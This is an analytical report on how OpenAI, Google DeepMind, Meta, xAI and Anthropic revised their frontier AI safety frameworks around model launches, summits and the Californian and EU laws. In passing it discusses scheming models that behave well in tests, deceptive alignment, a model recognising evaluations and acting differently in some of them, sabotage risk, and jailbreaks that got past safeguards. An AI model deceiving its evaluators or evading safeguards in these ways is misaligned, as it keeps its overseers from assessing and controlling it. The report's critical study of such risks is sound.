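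The main change was to how OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Under the 2023 framework, staff repeated the capability tests on the model after adding safeguards. If a model could explain how to grow a dangerous virus but had been trained to refuse, it would score zero on the repeated test, even though a user with a working jailbreak could still get all the answers. OpenAI called this approach "flawed" when replacing it. Staff now write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways a model could cause severe harm, matches each with safeguards, and gives evidence of how well they work, such as how often expert attackers get past them.

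The new method is better, but the standard is less definite. OpenAI used to need a particular rating that was defined in writing. Now the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company does not state what success rate or level of confidence is sufficient.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, reviewed the new framework for ailabwatch in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Stein-Perlman thought it was better structured than the old one, agreed with removing persuasion, and welcomed the attention to misaligned models used inside the company. The main complaint was that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't require a particular level of assurance. Stein-Perlman also thought the section on misalignment seemed especially weak, because OpenAI might accept good behaviour in tests as evidence that a model is safe, and a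 scheming model could behave well until after its release.

OpenAI also weakened two promises about testing, including its 2023 promise that independent third parties would audit its evaluations. Under version 2, it brings in outside testers when it decides that a release warrants them. Stein-Perlman called this "weaker but more honest", saying that OpenAI had ignored the earlier promise.

The other promise was to test versions of each model fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse. Version 2 mentions fine-tuning mainly for models whose weights OpenAI plans to release, and its change log does not list this change. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed the change and wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Goldman and Kahn reported that he was still happy overall to see the update. Other experts praised its clearer risk categories and its new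 coverage of models that replicate themselves or evade safeguards.

### The rival-release clause

OpenAI made no exception in 2023 for what its competitors might do. Under version 2, if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also:

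- judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

The argument for the clause is about marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what already exists. If a terrorist can get detailed help from a rival's unguarded model, strict filters on OpenAI's model prevent less harm but still obstruct legitimate biologists.

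Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said of the update that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the clause showed that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions. Stein-Perlman approved of the clause but did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals. A company that has promised to announce an adjustment may find it easier to admit that its safeguards are inadequate, which Stein-Perlman considered better than lowering them silently.

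The conditions would prevent a race to the bottom if OpenAI applied them strictly, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. Two companies could each conclude that the other is careless and take turns relaxing their rules. A rival's model barely above the High threshold could also let OpenAI loosen safeguards on a much more capable model of its own, unless OpenAI accounted for the difference when it assessed the overall risk.

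A rival's conduct could also influence a decision without OpenAI invoking the clause. Under a less noticed passage, which may matter more in practice, the Safety Advisory Group considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. This includes what other companies have released and how they protect it. The framework does not require OpenAI to acknowledge publicly that it has weighed this risk.

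OpenAI may have had reason to invoke the clause within three months. According to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without any safety information, and testers obtained detailed instructions for making nerve agents from it. Nobody established that Grok 4 met OpenAI's definition of High. Eight days after Grok 4's release, OpenAI launched its next major system with the full set of High safeguards.

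### Whether the 2023 text would have stopped o3

Version 2 eased o3's release only if the earlier version would have delayed or blocked it. OpenAI reported that neither o3 nor o4-mini reached High in any of the three categories it still tracked, but it used the new definitions. Its published results allow a rough check against the old definitions.

| Category in 2023 | What made a model High | Results for o3 |
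|---|---|---|
| Biological and other weapons | Enables people with basic training to create a threat, or experts to develop a new one | Helps experts plan how to reproduce a known threat; close to helping novices |
| Cybersecurity | Finds high-value flaws in hardened targets and shows how to exploit them, or carries out such an operation from a detailed strategy | Failed two simulated attacks, even with hints |
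| Model autonomy | Does open-ended, novel machine-learning work that is a significant step towards self-improvement | Reproduced 44% of a sample of OpenAI's code changes; scored 18% at replicating research papers |
| Persuasion | Matches a country-wide change agent | No published test |

In biology, o3's help to experts closely matches the old definition of Medium. OpenAI also wrote that several tests showed its models to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, an ability that would have made them High under either version. The old definition of High also covered helping an expert develop a new kind of threat. Version 2 drops this from High and mentions only "highly dangerous" new threats, which it places under Critical. OpenAI published no test of this ability for o3. But when outside experts tested the somewhat stronger ChatGPT agent for it in the summer, they found no significant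 help beyond existing resources, so o3 is unlikely to have crossed the old threshold this way.

The cybersecurity result is fairly clear. In the harder of OpenAI's two simulations, the model had to steal data from a small online shop. The model failed on its own and when given a rough plan, and succeeded only when staff supplied part of the solution as code. That is more help than the "detailed strategy" the old definition allowed. The shop was also not a hardened target, since one of its servers required no login.

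Model autonomy is harder to judge, because OpenAI's 2023 example of High was a code change that trains a new model. By April 2025, o3 could reproduce 44% of a sample of real code changes by OpenAI employees. But it was given a description of each change, so the work was much less open-ended than what counted as High under the old definition. METR estimated that o3 had an even chance of completing tasks that take people about an hour and a half. This was above METR's projection from earlier models, but still far from independent research.

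Persuasion is the only category in which outsiders cannot reconstruct a rating for o3, because OpenAI dropped the category the day before the launch. A High rating is improbable, since it required the persuasiveness of a country-wide change agent, which is far beyond that of a competent opinion writer. Still, the 2023 framework would have required OpenAI to rate o3 on persuasion.

A strict reading of that text could also have required more biology tests. OpenAI tested a "helpful-only" version of o3, trained not to refuse requests, but did not report testing one fine-tuned for biological misuse. Such a version might have scored higher, and o3 was close enough to the threshold for this to matter. The requirement would probably not have delayed the launch, since Stein-Perlman found that OpenAI had disregarded it before.

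The old framework would therefore probably have allowed both models, most likely with Medium ratings. A simpler explanation for the one-day gap is that OpenAI had finished a long-planned rewrite and wanted its next major models to be the first assessed under it. If it had published a week later, it would have launched o3 under rules it was about to replace.

### From the June warning to the first High release

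OpenAI knew before it revised the framework that its models would probably reach High in biology before any other category. It had described them as on the cusp of High in its system card for deep research, a web research tool that it assessed under the 2023 framework. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) warned on 18 June that upcoming models would reach High, although o3 remained below it.

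Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected "some of the successors of our o3 reasoning model" to reach that level, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk* (2025). That report drew on an interview in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), where Heidecke said that safeguards would need "near perfection" and that human reviewers must quickly catch whatever automated detection misses.

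The first such release, ChatGPT agent, came on 17 July 2025, 93 days after version 2. It can browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks for a user. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* described it as the first OpenAI system to receive that classification. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card says the company had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. The company treated the launch as High as a precaution, because small improvements could together carry a model across the threshold even if none looked decisive alone.

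SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that ChatGPT agent performed about as well as o3, except on tasks that involve gathering information from many sources, where it did better. It correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions of that kind, while o3 had averaged 1.5. Seven experts who each spent three to five hours with a version without safeguards thought it could greatly speed up the work of people with laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgment, and some of its mistakes could set back even semi-experienced users by months.

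Once OpenAI decided to treat the system as High, version 2 of the framework required a Safeguards Report. The company modelled how an attacker might make a weapon, trained the system to withhold dangerous details, and added automated monitoring and penalties for suspicious accounts. The UK's AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks. Transformer reported that OpenAI fixed all seven before the release. The Safety Advisory Group then found that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk.

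Version 2 probably did not make this launch possible. Under the 2023 text, OpenAI would have repeated its tests on the safeguarded system, which would probably have refused the dangerous questions and been rated Medium or lower. The launch versions of o3 had already refused every operational planning step in one such test. On a stricter reading, staff also had to test the "worst known case" after mitigations, and each of the seven attacks could have returned the rating to High. But OpenAI would have needed only to fix the vulnerabilities, which it did anyway. Because of the Safeguards Report, OpenAI arguably had to do more for this release than it would have under the old rule.

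One change in the biology thresholds could still loosen the requirements for a later model. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI counted a model as Critical if it enabled anyone, trained or not, to create a known biological threat. Version 2 has no such provision, so OpenAI could now treat a model that can guide a layperson through the process as High and release it with safeguards. The 2023 framework would have required mitigations before development could continue. According to the experts who tested it, ChatGPT agent was well short of being able to guide a layperson in this way.

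OpenAI soon relied on the new rules for High models. In August 2025, it applied the same biology classification to GPT-5's reasoning model, according to the *GPT-5* system card. A year later, it treated new ChatGPT models, including the default for free users, as High in both biology and cybersecurity, according to its *GPT-5.6 August update*. OpenAI first used the Critical level in 2026, for Astra's cyber capabilities, before it had rewritten the framework.

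## Revisions that followed summit and legal deadlines: Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Between 3 and 10 February 2025, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI each published a document about how they manage dangerous capabilities. All four had signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, promising to publish a framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February. The shared deadline explains why these documents came out close to several launches, but a company meeting such a deadline can still write rules that suit it.

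### The Paris deadline

| Company | Document | Next major launch | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | First framework, 3 February | Llama 4, 5 April | 61 |
| Google DeepMind | Version 2.0, 4 February | Gemini 2.0, general release, 5 February | 1 |
| OpenAI | Progress report, 7 February | GPT-4.5, 27 February | 20 |
| xAI | Draft framework, 10 February | Grok 3, 17 February | 7 |

Other companies published around the same time. By March, METR (2025) could include G42's framework in its comparison and noted that IBM and Samsung had responded to the Seoul commitments with similar documents. Since so many companies published at once, the summit explains the dates better than anything the companies had in development.

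The summit deadline explains Meta's date best, because Meta had no earlier framework and its new one opens by citing the Seoul commitments (Meta, 2025). Google is a weaker case, because it had published version 1.0 days before the Seoul summit and could have kept its promise without a revision. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) did connect version 2.0 with the Paris summit. The one-day gap between version 2.0 and the release of Gemini 2.0 Flash is harmless mainly because Google had offered an experimental version of the model since December 2024, while version 1.0 was in force, so it did not need the new text to release the model.

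OpenAI met the deadline with a progress report and did not revise its framework until April, so the deadline did not force companies to rewrite existing rules.

### What California and the European Union require

Since 2026, the more important outside dates have come from legislation. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its rules on frameworks cover developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for a company's failure to follow its own framework.

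That penalty gives developers a reason to promise less. Since the start of 2026, a company that misses one of its own numerical limits has risked a fine as well as embarrassment, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to remove the number.

The European Commission published its Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce those duties were due to start a year later. Signatories must keep a changelog for their safety framework and give the EU's AI Office each update within five business days of confirming it. They must reassess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have grounds to think it is no longer adequate, for instance because a model's abilities have changed materially.

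The 12-month period starts when a company releases a model that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, so a company that launches its main model every spring will tend to review its framework every spring. The code also requires companies to reassess when a much more capable model is approaching, which a company preparing for that model would do anyway.

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework of 28 May 2026 in response to these rules. The rules explain the document's existence better than its publication date, because OpenAI published it 147 days after the Californian law took effect and 66 days before the EU's enforcement powers were due to begin.

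OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing its most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The new document applies the relevant parts of the framework to specific legal duties, so comparing its date with the nearest model launch, as if it were a revision, would mean little. It does cover "harmful manipulation", one of four risks that the EU code requires signatories to assess, although OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework 13 months earlier.

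### Google DeepMind's four versions

Google DeepMind lists four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework. The company calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

| Version | Main changes | Next Gemini generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 17 May 2024 | First set of thresholds | Gemini 2.0 Flash, experimental, 11 December 2024 (208 days) |
| 2.0, 4 February 2025 | Approach to deceptive models; deployment procedures for misuse risks | Gemini 2.5 Pro, experimental, 25 March 2025 (49 days) |
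| 3.0, 22 September 2025 | Threshold for harmful manipulation; new threshold definitions; safety reviews for some internal use | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 (57 days) |
| 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Lower "tracked" levels; stronger security against misuse | Gemini 4 (at least 138 days) |

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) set out how it would detect and monitor deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to cooperate while pursuing its own goals. This mostly added to the rules.

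Version 3.0 deserves more scrutiny because one of Google's models had recently come close to a threshold. Google sets an early-warning level below each threshold to allow time to prepare safeguards. In 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the early-warning level for help with cyberattacks, but not the threshold itself. Google then redefined that threshold before it released Gemini 3 Pro. Under version 2.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could cut the cost of high-impact cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more, whereas version 3.0 requires it to give enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

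In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) said that Google had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that warrant the strictest treatment. If the sharper definitions cover fewer threats, fewer models will cross the threshold, so the change may have loosened the framework. A model came near a threshold, Google redefined the threshold, and the next model launched 57 days later, which is also consistent with Google revising the framework to accommodate its models.

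Still, the old definition would probably not have stopped the release of Gemini 3 Pro. Google can launch a model that crosses a threshold if it first reviews a safety case, a detailed argument that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level. The new wording is also defensible, since a tenfold saving matters little if defenders stop the cheaper attacks as easily as the expensive ones. But expected harm is harder to measure than cost. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the new threshold, and outsiders cannot easily work out whether it would have reached the old one.

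Other parts of version 3.0 were stricter. Google extended its safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research, because such models might do harm without being released. It also added the threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The EU code, which Google had signed, had listed the same risk 74 days earlier. Flynn and colleagues credited Google's own research on manipulation and did not mention the code, but the code may well have influenced what Google added and when.

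In version 3.1, Google added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas to spot less extreme risks sooner. By contrast, OpenAI had abolished its Low and Medium ratings a year earlier. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* also welcomed a higher security standard for misuse risks, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals to an existing standard from RAND, a research organisation. It criticised the new governance section as thin and Google for still relying on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

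Version 3.1 is hard to interpret as an accommodation, because it mostly added requirements and no new generation of Gemini was close to release. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), Gemini 4 was still in training on 2 September, when Google released the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### xAI's draft and the framework that followed Grok 4

In the draft it published for the Paris summit, xAI (2025) said it expected the framework to apply to future models "not currently in development". This excluded Grok 3, which came out a week later. If development includes training, it also excluded Grok 4, because xAI (2025) later disclosed that training for both models began in about September 2024. On that reading, xAI published a draft by the deadline without placing any requirement on its next two major models.

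xAI reissued the draft, dated 20 February, three days after launching Grok 3. In both copies, xAI promised an updated version within three months, a deadline that fell in May. It launched Grok 4 on 9 July without a final framework and, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4* (2025), without a safety report. xAI published the final framework on 20 August, 42 days later. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out the missed deadline and said that xAI had never implemented the draft.

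The August text, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), contains two numerical conditions for deployment:

- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal test about biology and chemistry.
- It must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

The second limit is lenient, since a model that lies under pressure 49% of the time would pass. A company that writes its limits after a launch can also check its current model's scores and choose limits the model already meets. This too would be accommodation, but it would not show up in lead time because the revision followed the launch.

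xAI also claimed in the framework that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. AI Lab Watch noted reports from the same day that xAI had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with Grok. A week later, Elon Musk, xAI's chief executive, said that an engineer had taken the company's entire code repository. Neither incident proves that anyone could have stolen the weights, but the second makes the claim hard to believe, since outside attackers can work through insiders.

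xAI next revised the framework on 30 December 2025, two days before the Californian law took effect and 43 days after it launched Grok 4.1. It renamed the document and declared that it complied with the law. In August, xAI had focused on events that cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. In December, it adopted the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The two numerical limits stayed. This is the clearest example of a revision that followed a legal date, because the law accounts for both its timing and much of the new wording.

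The next version, effective 30 June 2026, is harder to judge. xAI (2026) adopted terms from the EU code, added harmful manipulation, and made an acceptable level of risk a condition for releasing a model. It also took cyberattacks more seriously than in December, when it had relied on training its models to refuse because those models were less capable than a human professional. By June, xAI acknowledged that frontier models could give meaningful help with finding targets and developing attacks, and listed filters and monitoring among its safeguards.

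But xAI had removed both numerical limits and the names of the tests. Instead, it says that it "may utilize public and internal benchmarks" and that its final decision reflects an overall judgment of the evidence. Outsiders can therefore no longer check a published score against a stated limit.

EU enforcement was due to start 33 days later, which may explain why xAI revised its framework in June. It does not explain why xAI deleted both numerical limits, because the code calls for signatories to set measurable risk levels. xAI may have deleted them to avoid fines in California, although it had kept both in December, in a version written specifically for California's law. Deleting the only numerical limits looks like a material change. If it was, the law's 30-day rule required xAI to publish a justification by 30 July.

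### Meta's new rules on launch day

Meta published its second framework on 8 April 2026, the same day it launched Muse Spark, its first major model release since Llama 4. No summit or legal deadline fell near that date. California's annual review might explain why Meta revised the framework in 2026, but the launch probably explains the choice of day.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* changed what happens when a model reaches the two upper risk levels.

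| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Label at High | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Condition for releasing a High model | Safeguards reduce the risk to moderate | Meta has implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Access to a High model | Core research team only | "Heightened access controls" on the weights |
| Label at Critical | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
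| Development at Critical | Pauses while Meta investigates, and stops if it finds no adequate safeguards | Continues only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels |

These changes matter because Muse Spark reached the High threshold. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), the company could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would materially contribute to a chemical or biological attack. After adding refusals, monitoring and measures against persistent misuse, Meta rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower".

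Muse Spark could probably have launched under the old framework, and the new label at High mostly describes what the old rule already allowed. The old label suggested that Meta could not release such a model, but the instructions beneath it told Meta to reduce the risk of a High model to moderate, which was the level for release. The review *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, interpreted the 2025 text in the same way. Meta also kept control of the safeguards, because it offered Muse Spark through its own app and website and gave only selected users a preview for software developers. It had given up that control with Llama 4 by releasing the weights.

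The change to access is a clearer loosening. Under the old text, only a core research team could use a High model before launch, while Meta was still building the safeguards. If Meta had rated Muse Spark High at that stage, the old rule would have kept the model from most employees. The new text requires tighter control of the weights but does not limit access to one team. Meta also removed the automatic pause for an investigation at the Critical level, a change that Muse Spark did not need but a later model might.

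Meta tightened other parts of the framework. The old cyber threshold involved breaking into a corporate network with the best available protection, which the Forum review described as a very high bar. The new one involves networks with typical protection, if the attack could cause mass casualties or significant financial loss. Meta also added loss of control as a third area of risk, including the danger that a model behaves differently in tests than in use.

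That addition looks like preparation for Muse Spark. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had examined before. Meta followed up and found that this had some effect on the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) said that this was no reason to block the release. The 2025 framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so it would not have required Meta to consider the model's recognition of tests.

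Meta explained the revision the same day in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which called the framework "significantly updated and more rigorous" and cited the wider range of risks and the new safety reports. It did not mention the new labels, the wider access to High models or the end of the automatic pause, so a reader would have had to compare the two frameworks to find these changes.

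Neither launch-day post mentioned that Muse Spark had reached the High risk level before safeguards. Meta wrote that the model fell "within safe margins" in every category it measured and referred readers to the safety report for the full results. The report is dated 28 April, 20 days after the launch. Unless Meta had released an earlier edition, outsiders could not tell on launch day that the model had reached a risk level whose rules the company had just rewritten.

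Meta soon used those rules again. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July, it could not rule out a High rating in chemistry and biology or in cybersecurity, where it had rated the first Muse Spark moderate or lower three months earlier. Meta added safeguards in both areas and released the model.

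## Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's promise to hold back a dangerous model regardless of what its competitors did. On the same day, employees began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model the company had trained. The old policy would probably have allowed that use. But Anthropic's leaders rewrote the policy partly because they thought their models might well become capable enough within two years that the old version would have forced a long pause.

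### The promise to pause

In version 2.2, Anthropic had promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" if its safeguards could not keep the risk acceptably low. The promise applied even if every other developer carried on. But in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) points out that Anthropic had always stated that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, wrote the post in a personal capacity. He concedes that readers could easily take the old policy for a binding promise to pause even if others did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

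In version 3.0, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks all developers should do. It writes that it "cannot commit to following" its industry recommendations "unilaterally". The two lists differ most for the most dangerous abilities. If a model could help a team of experts make a biological weapon far worse than COVID-19, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong argument that even well-resourced groups could not misuse or steal the model. That would probably require security close to SL4, the second-highest level on a scale devised by RAND. Anthropic promises protections for its own models that are at least as strong as ASL-3 and extended to more uses.

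A promise to delay survives in an appendix, for two situations:

- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

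A highly capable model is one that could replace or dramatically speed up large, top-tier research teams in a field that matters for international security. For now, Anthropic tests this only for AI research, by the standard it used for AI R&D-5, two years of progress in one year. A model that is dangerous in some other way could therefore trigger neither promise.

Purnell, in Bloomberg's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers*, summarised the new rule as meaning that Anthropic will not delay if it believes it lacks a significant lead. This leaves out the second situation, in which Anthropic might have to wait without being ahead. It also makes the first situation sound broader than it is, since a lead counts only if the model is highly capable. Both promises depend on evidence about competitors' unreleased models, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. Karnofsky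 expected little benefit or harm from this part of the policy.

In version 3.1, the first of four smaller revisions by July, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development even if the policy does not require it, a freedom any company has without a policy.

### Roadmaps and Risk Reports

Anthropic replaced the old requirements with two kinds of public document. One of these, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists its goals for security, alignment, safeguards and public policy. One early goal was to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. Another was to get better at finding weaknesses in its own safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting such flaws. Anthropic calls these goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and will grade its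 own progress. It can change them, though it says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it failed to reach it.

The other document is a Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. For each main danger, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. It must acknowledge a significant risk even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on comparison with competitors, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve it.

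Outside review is mandatory only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewer then sees a nearly complete version and publishes an assessment. Karnofsky thought the requirement should ideally start at a lower level of capability, and attributed the higher threshold partly to lack of time. Anthropic had already begun trial reviews.

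| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready for a dangerous model | Anthropic must not train or deploy it | Anthropic must delay only in the two situations above |
| Future safeguards | Levels such as ASL-4, mostly undefined | Goals in a Roadmap, and recommendations to the industry |
| What the public receives | Summaries of reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports, with some redactions |
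| Models used only inside the company | Access controls and monitoring, if ASL-3 applies | Also covered in Risk Reports if they add significant risk |

The rewrite therefore tightened Anthropic's duties to disclose and loosened its duties to act. Outsiders can now read more of the company's reasoning, but if they find it weak, they will rarely be able to point to a rule Anthropic has broken. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, valued the new documents but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

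Karnofsky accepted that nothing in the policy forces a Risk Report or a Roadmap to be good. The hope was that people would compare different companies' documents and press the companies with worse ones to improve. That could work for readers with the time and expertise to compare hundreds of pages, but a broken promise to pause would have been much easier to notice.

### Why Anthropic changed the policy

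Anthropic's announcement gave three reasons for the rewrite, which reinforce one another. The first was a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. By early 2026, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether it was, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models came out before such studies could finish.

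The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a dangerous threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act too. Instead, governments had turned towards competition and economic growth. The third was that one company might not be able to put in place the safeguards for the highest levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found that SL5, the highest security level, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

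Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 in a way that made compliance easy, but decided that this would betray the spirit of the policy. It chose instead to "restructure the RSP before we reach these higher levels". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

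This change rests on an argument about total risk. If one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses influence and the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic gave up the promise because it predicted this situation, which it acknowledged "has not yet arisen".

Karnofsky also complained about how the old rules affected work inside the company. ASL-3 had given staff a difficult but achievable goal, and many teams cooperated to make the models resistant to jailbreaks. But employees disagreed about whether the ASL-3 security standard covered sophisticated insiders, the subject of the May 2025 footnote. ASL-4 was worse, because staff could either attempt ambitious projects that would probably fail or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirements did not take effect soon.

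The old rules also gave anyone judging a model an incentive to understate its abilities. A finding that it had crossed CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 could have stopped Anthropic's development for years. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions as a result. This pressure is a good argument against attaching a severe penalty to a subjective test. It also gives outsiders a reason to want someone other than the developer to apply the test, which version 3.0 leaves to Anthropic.

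### The statement of 10 February

Judgments about whether a model had crossed a capability threshold were becoming more subjective. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, it announced that the model had not crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, though that was becoming harder to rule out.

The old policy would not have required Anthropic to pause if it had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. It would have required ASL-3 security, which the company already had, and an "affirmative case", a written account of how the company had dealt with the risk of misalignment. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Opus 4.6 with the statement on 10 February. That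 report probably covered much of what an affirmative case would have needed, so Anthropic had little to gain by denying that the model had crossed the threshold.

Fourteen days later, Anthropic replaced AI R&D-4 with a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough access and skill to carry out catastrophic sabotage. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the new threshold as similar in spirit to AI R&D-4 and said that several of its past models would probably meet it. This suggests that Anthropic did not make the change to escape AI R&D-4, although the new threshold has lighter consequences. Anthropic must describe the risk and its precautions in Risk Reports, and says that it expects to meet its own recommendation to the industry but cannot guarantee it.

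In version 3.0, Anthropic kept the AI R&D-5 threshold under another name but dropped its requirement of at least ASL-4 security. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt strong security at this level, while its own plan consists of research projects, monitoring, tests and reports.

### Mythos Preview and the shared date

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Launch of Claude Opus 4.6 | 19 before |
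| 10 February | Statement that Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4 | 14 before |
| 17 February | Launch of Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 before |
| 24 February | Early version of Mythos Preview enters internal use | Same day |
| 7 April | Limited release of Mythos Preview | 42 after |

Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 launched under version 2.2, so neither needed the new text. Mythos Preview is the only model here that the rewrite could have helped. According to its system card, early training results suggested that it would be very capable. Anthropic was concerned enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before giving employees wide access, to make sure the model would not damage the company's own systems. The first early version became available inside the company on 24 February, the same day the new policy took effect. Anthropic therefore knew by then that the model was unusual,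 but the system card does not explain why the dates match.

Under the old policy, Mythos Preview would have needed ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic already had, and perhaps an affirmative case about misalignment. Anthropic published a separate assessment of that risk with the model's limited release in April. The old policy might have required the assessment sooner, but Anthropic wrote it within six weeks, so the requirement would not have delayed the model for long.

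The expensive requirements would have applied only at the CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 thresholds. In April, Anthropic concluded that the model had reached neither threshold's replacement, but it held its conclusion about AI research "with less confidence than for any prior model". Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold or treat the model as having crossed it. Under version 3.0, the AI research threshold applies only once Anthropic determines that a model has reached it, so unresolved doubt no longer triggers any requirements.

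This is the best reason to suspect that Anthropic rewrote the policy with Mythos Preview in mind, but it is fairly weak. The model had improved faster than the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed this to causes other than AI speeding up its research, and it could have made the same argument under version 2.2. Karnofsky had also been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, and wished that it had gone faster. Mythos Preview may have affected when Anthropic finished the rewrite, but it can hardly have been the reason for starting it.

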